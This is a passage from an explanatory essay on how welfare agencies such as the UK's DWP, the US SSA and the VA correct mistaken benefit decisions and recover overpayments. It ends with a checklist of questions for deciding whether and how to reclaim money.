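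DWP kept collecting debts while it prepared to reassess them. The minister said in February 2026 that the department had to balance fairness to carers against its duty to taxpayers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee asked DWP to show that demanding money it might later have to cancel was worth the cost. Pausing collection would have been fairer, at least for carers with uneven wages, since many of these debts were already years old. Cases were still pending in October, when the minister repeated, in an answer in the UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), that people didn't need to do anything.

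Carers can ask DWP to waive a debt that is damaging their health or welfare. This safeguard has the same weakness as an appeal, because it depends on people asking for it, and hardly anyone does. DWP received 18 such requests in 2025–26 and approved three, according to a September answer in the UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). About 86,900 people owed money because of their earnings in February 2025.

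From 2030–31, carers will lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. Carers and officials will still make mistakes, but someone who earns £1 a week too much for a year will owe £52 instead of about £4,500.

### Taking back a grant is a new decision

Undoing a favorable decision is itself an adverse decision, and it can be wrong, as some of SSA's reversals of disability grants probably were. The person affected therefore needs the same protection as someone refused at the start: notice, reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal. The notice and the chance to reply should come before the organization acts, unless someone else is in danger.

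VA had good rules, but its Chicago office often didn't follow them. Inspectors examined 25 corrections of administrative errors from fiscal 2019 and found that staff had mishandled 22. In ten cases, staff had reduced or stopped payments without giving or recording proper notice. They had also wrongly collected about $5,900 from eight veterans and underpaid six by a total of about $59,100. The inspectors chose nine of the 25 cases because they were likely to have seriously affected veterans, so the failure rate for all corrections may have been lower. Staff said they rarely handled such cases and found some of the guidance unclear. A small trained team would probably make fewer mistakes, and someone should regularly check a sample of its corrections.

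### Questions for deciding a case

1. Was the decision clearly wrong under the rules in force at the time? If it was borderline, leave it until the next regular review.
2. Does it endanger or seriously disadvantage someone else now? If so, suspend it quickly and offer a prompt hearing.
3. Will it keep costing money? If so, correct it from now on, after notice and a chance to reply.
4. Did the person cause the mistake, or should she have noticed it? If neither, let her keep what she has received.
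5. If she was at fault, how much would she have owed if the organization had acted promptly? Subtract anything the mistake cost her in other benefits, and ask for no more than the remainder.
6. Can she repay that amount without hardship, and is it worth more than the cost of collecting it? If not, reduce it or write it off.
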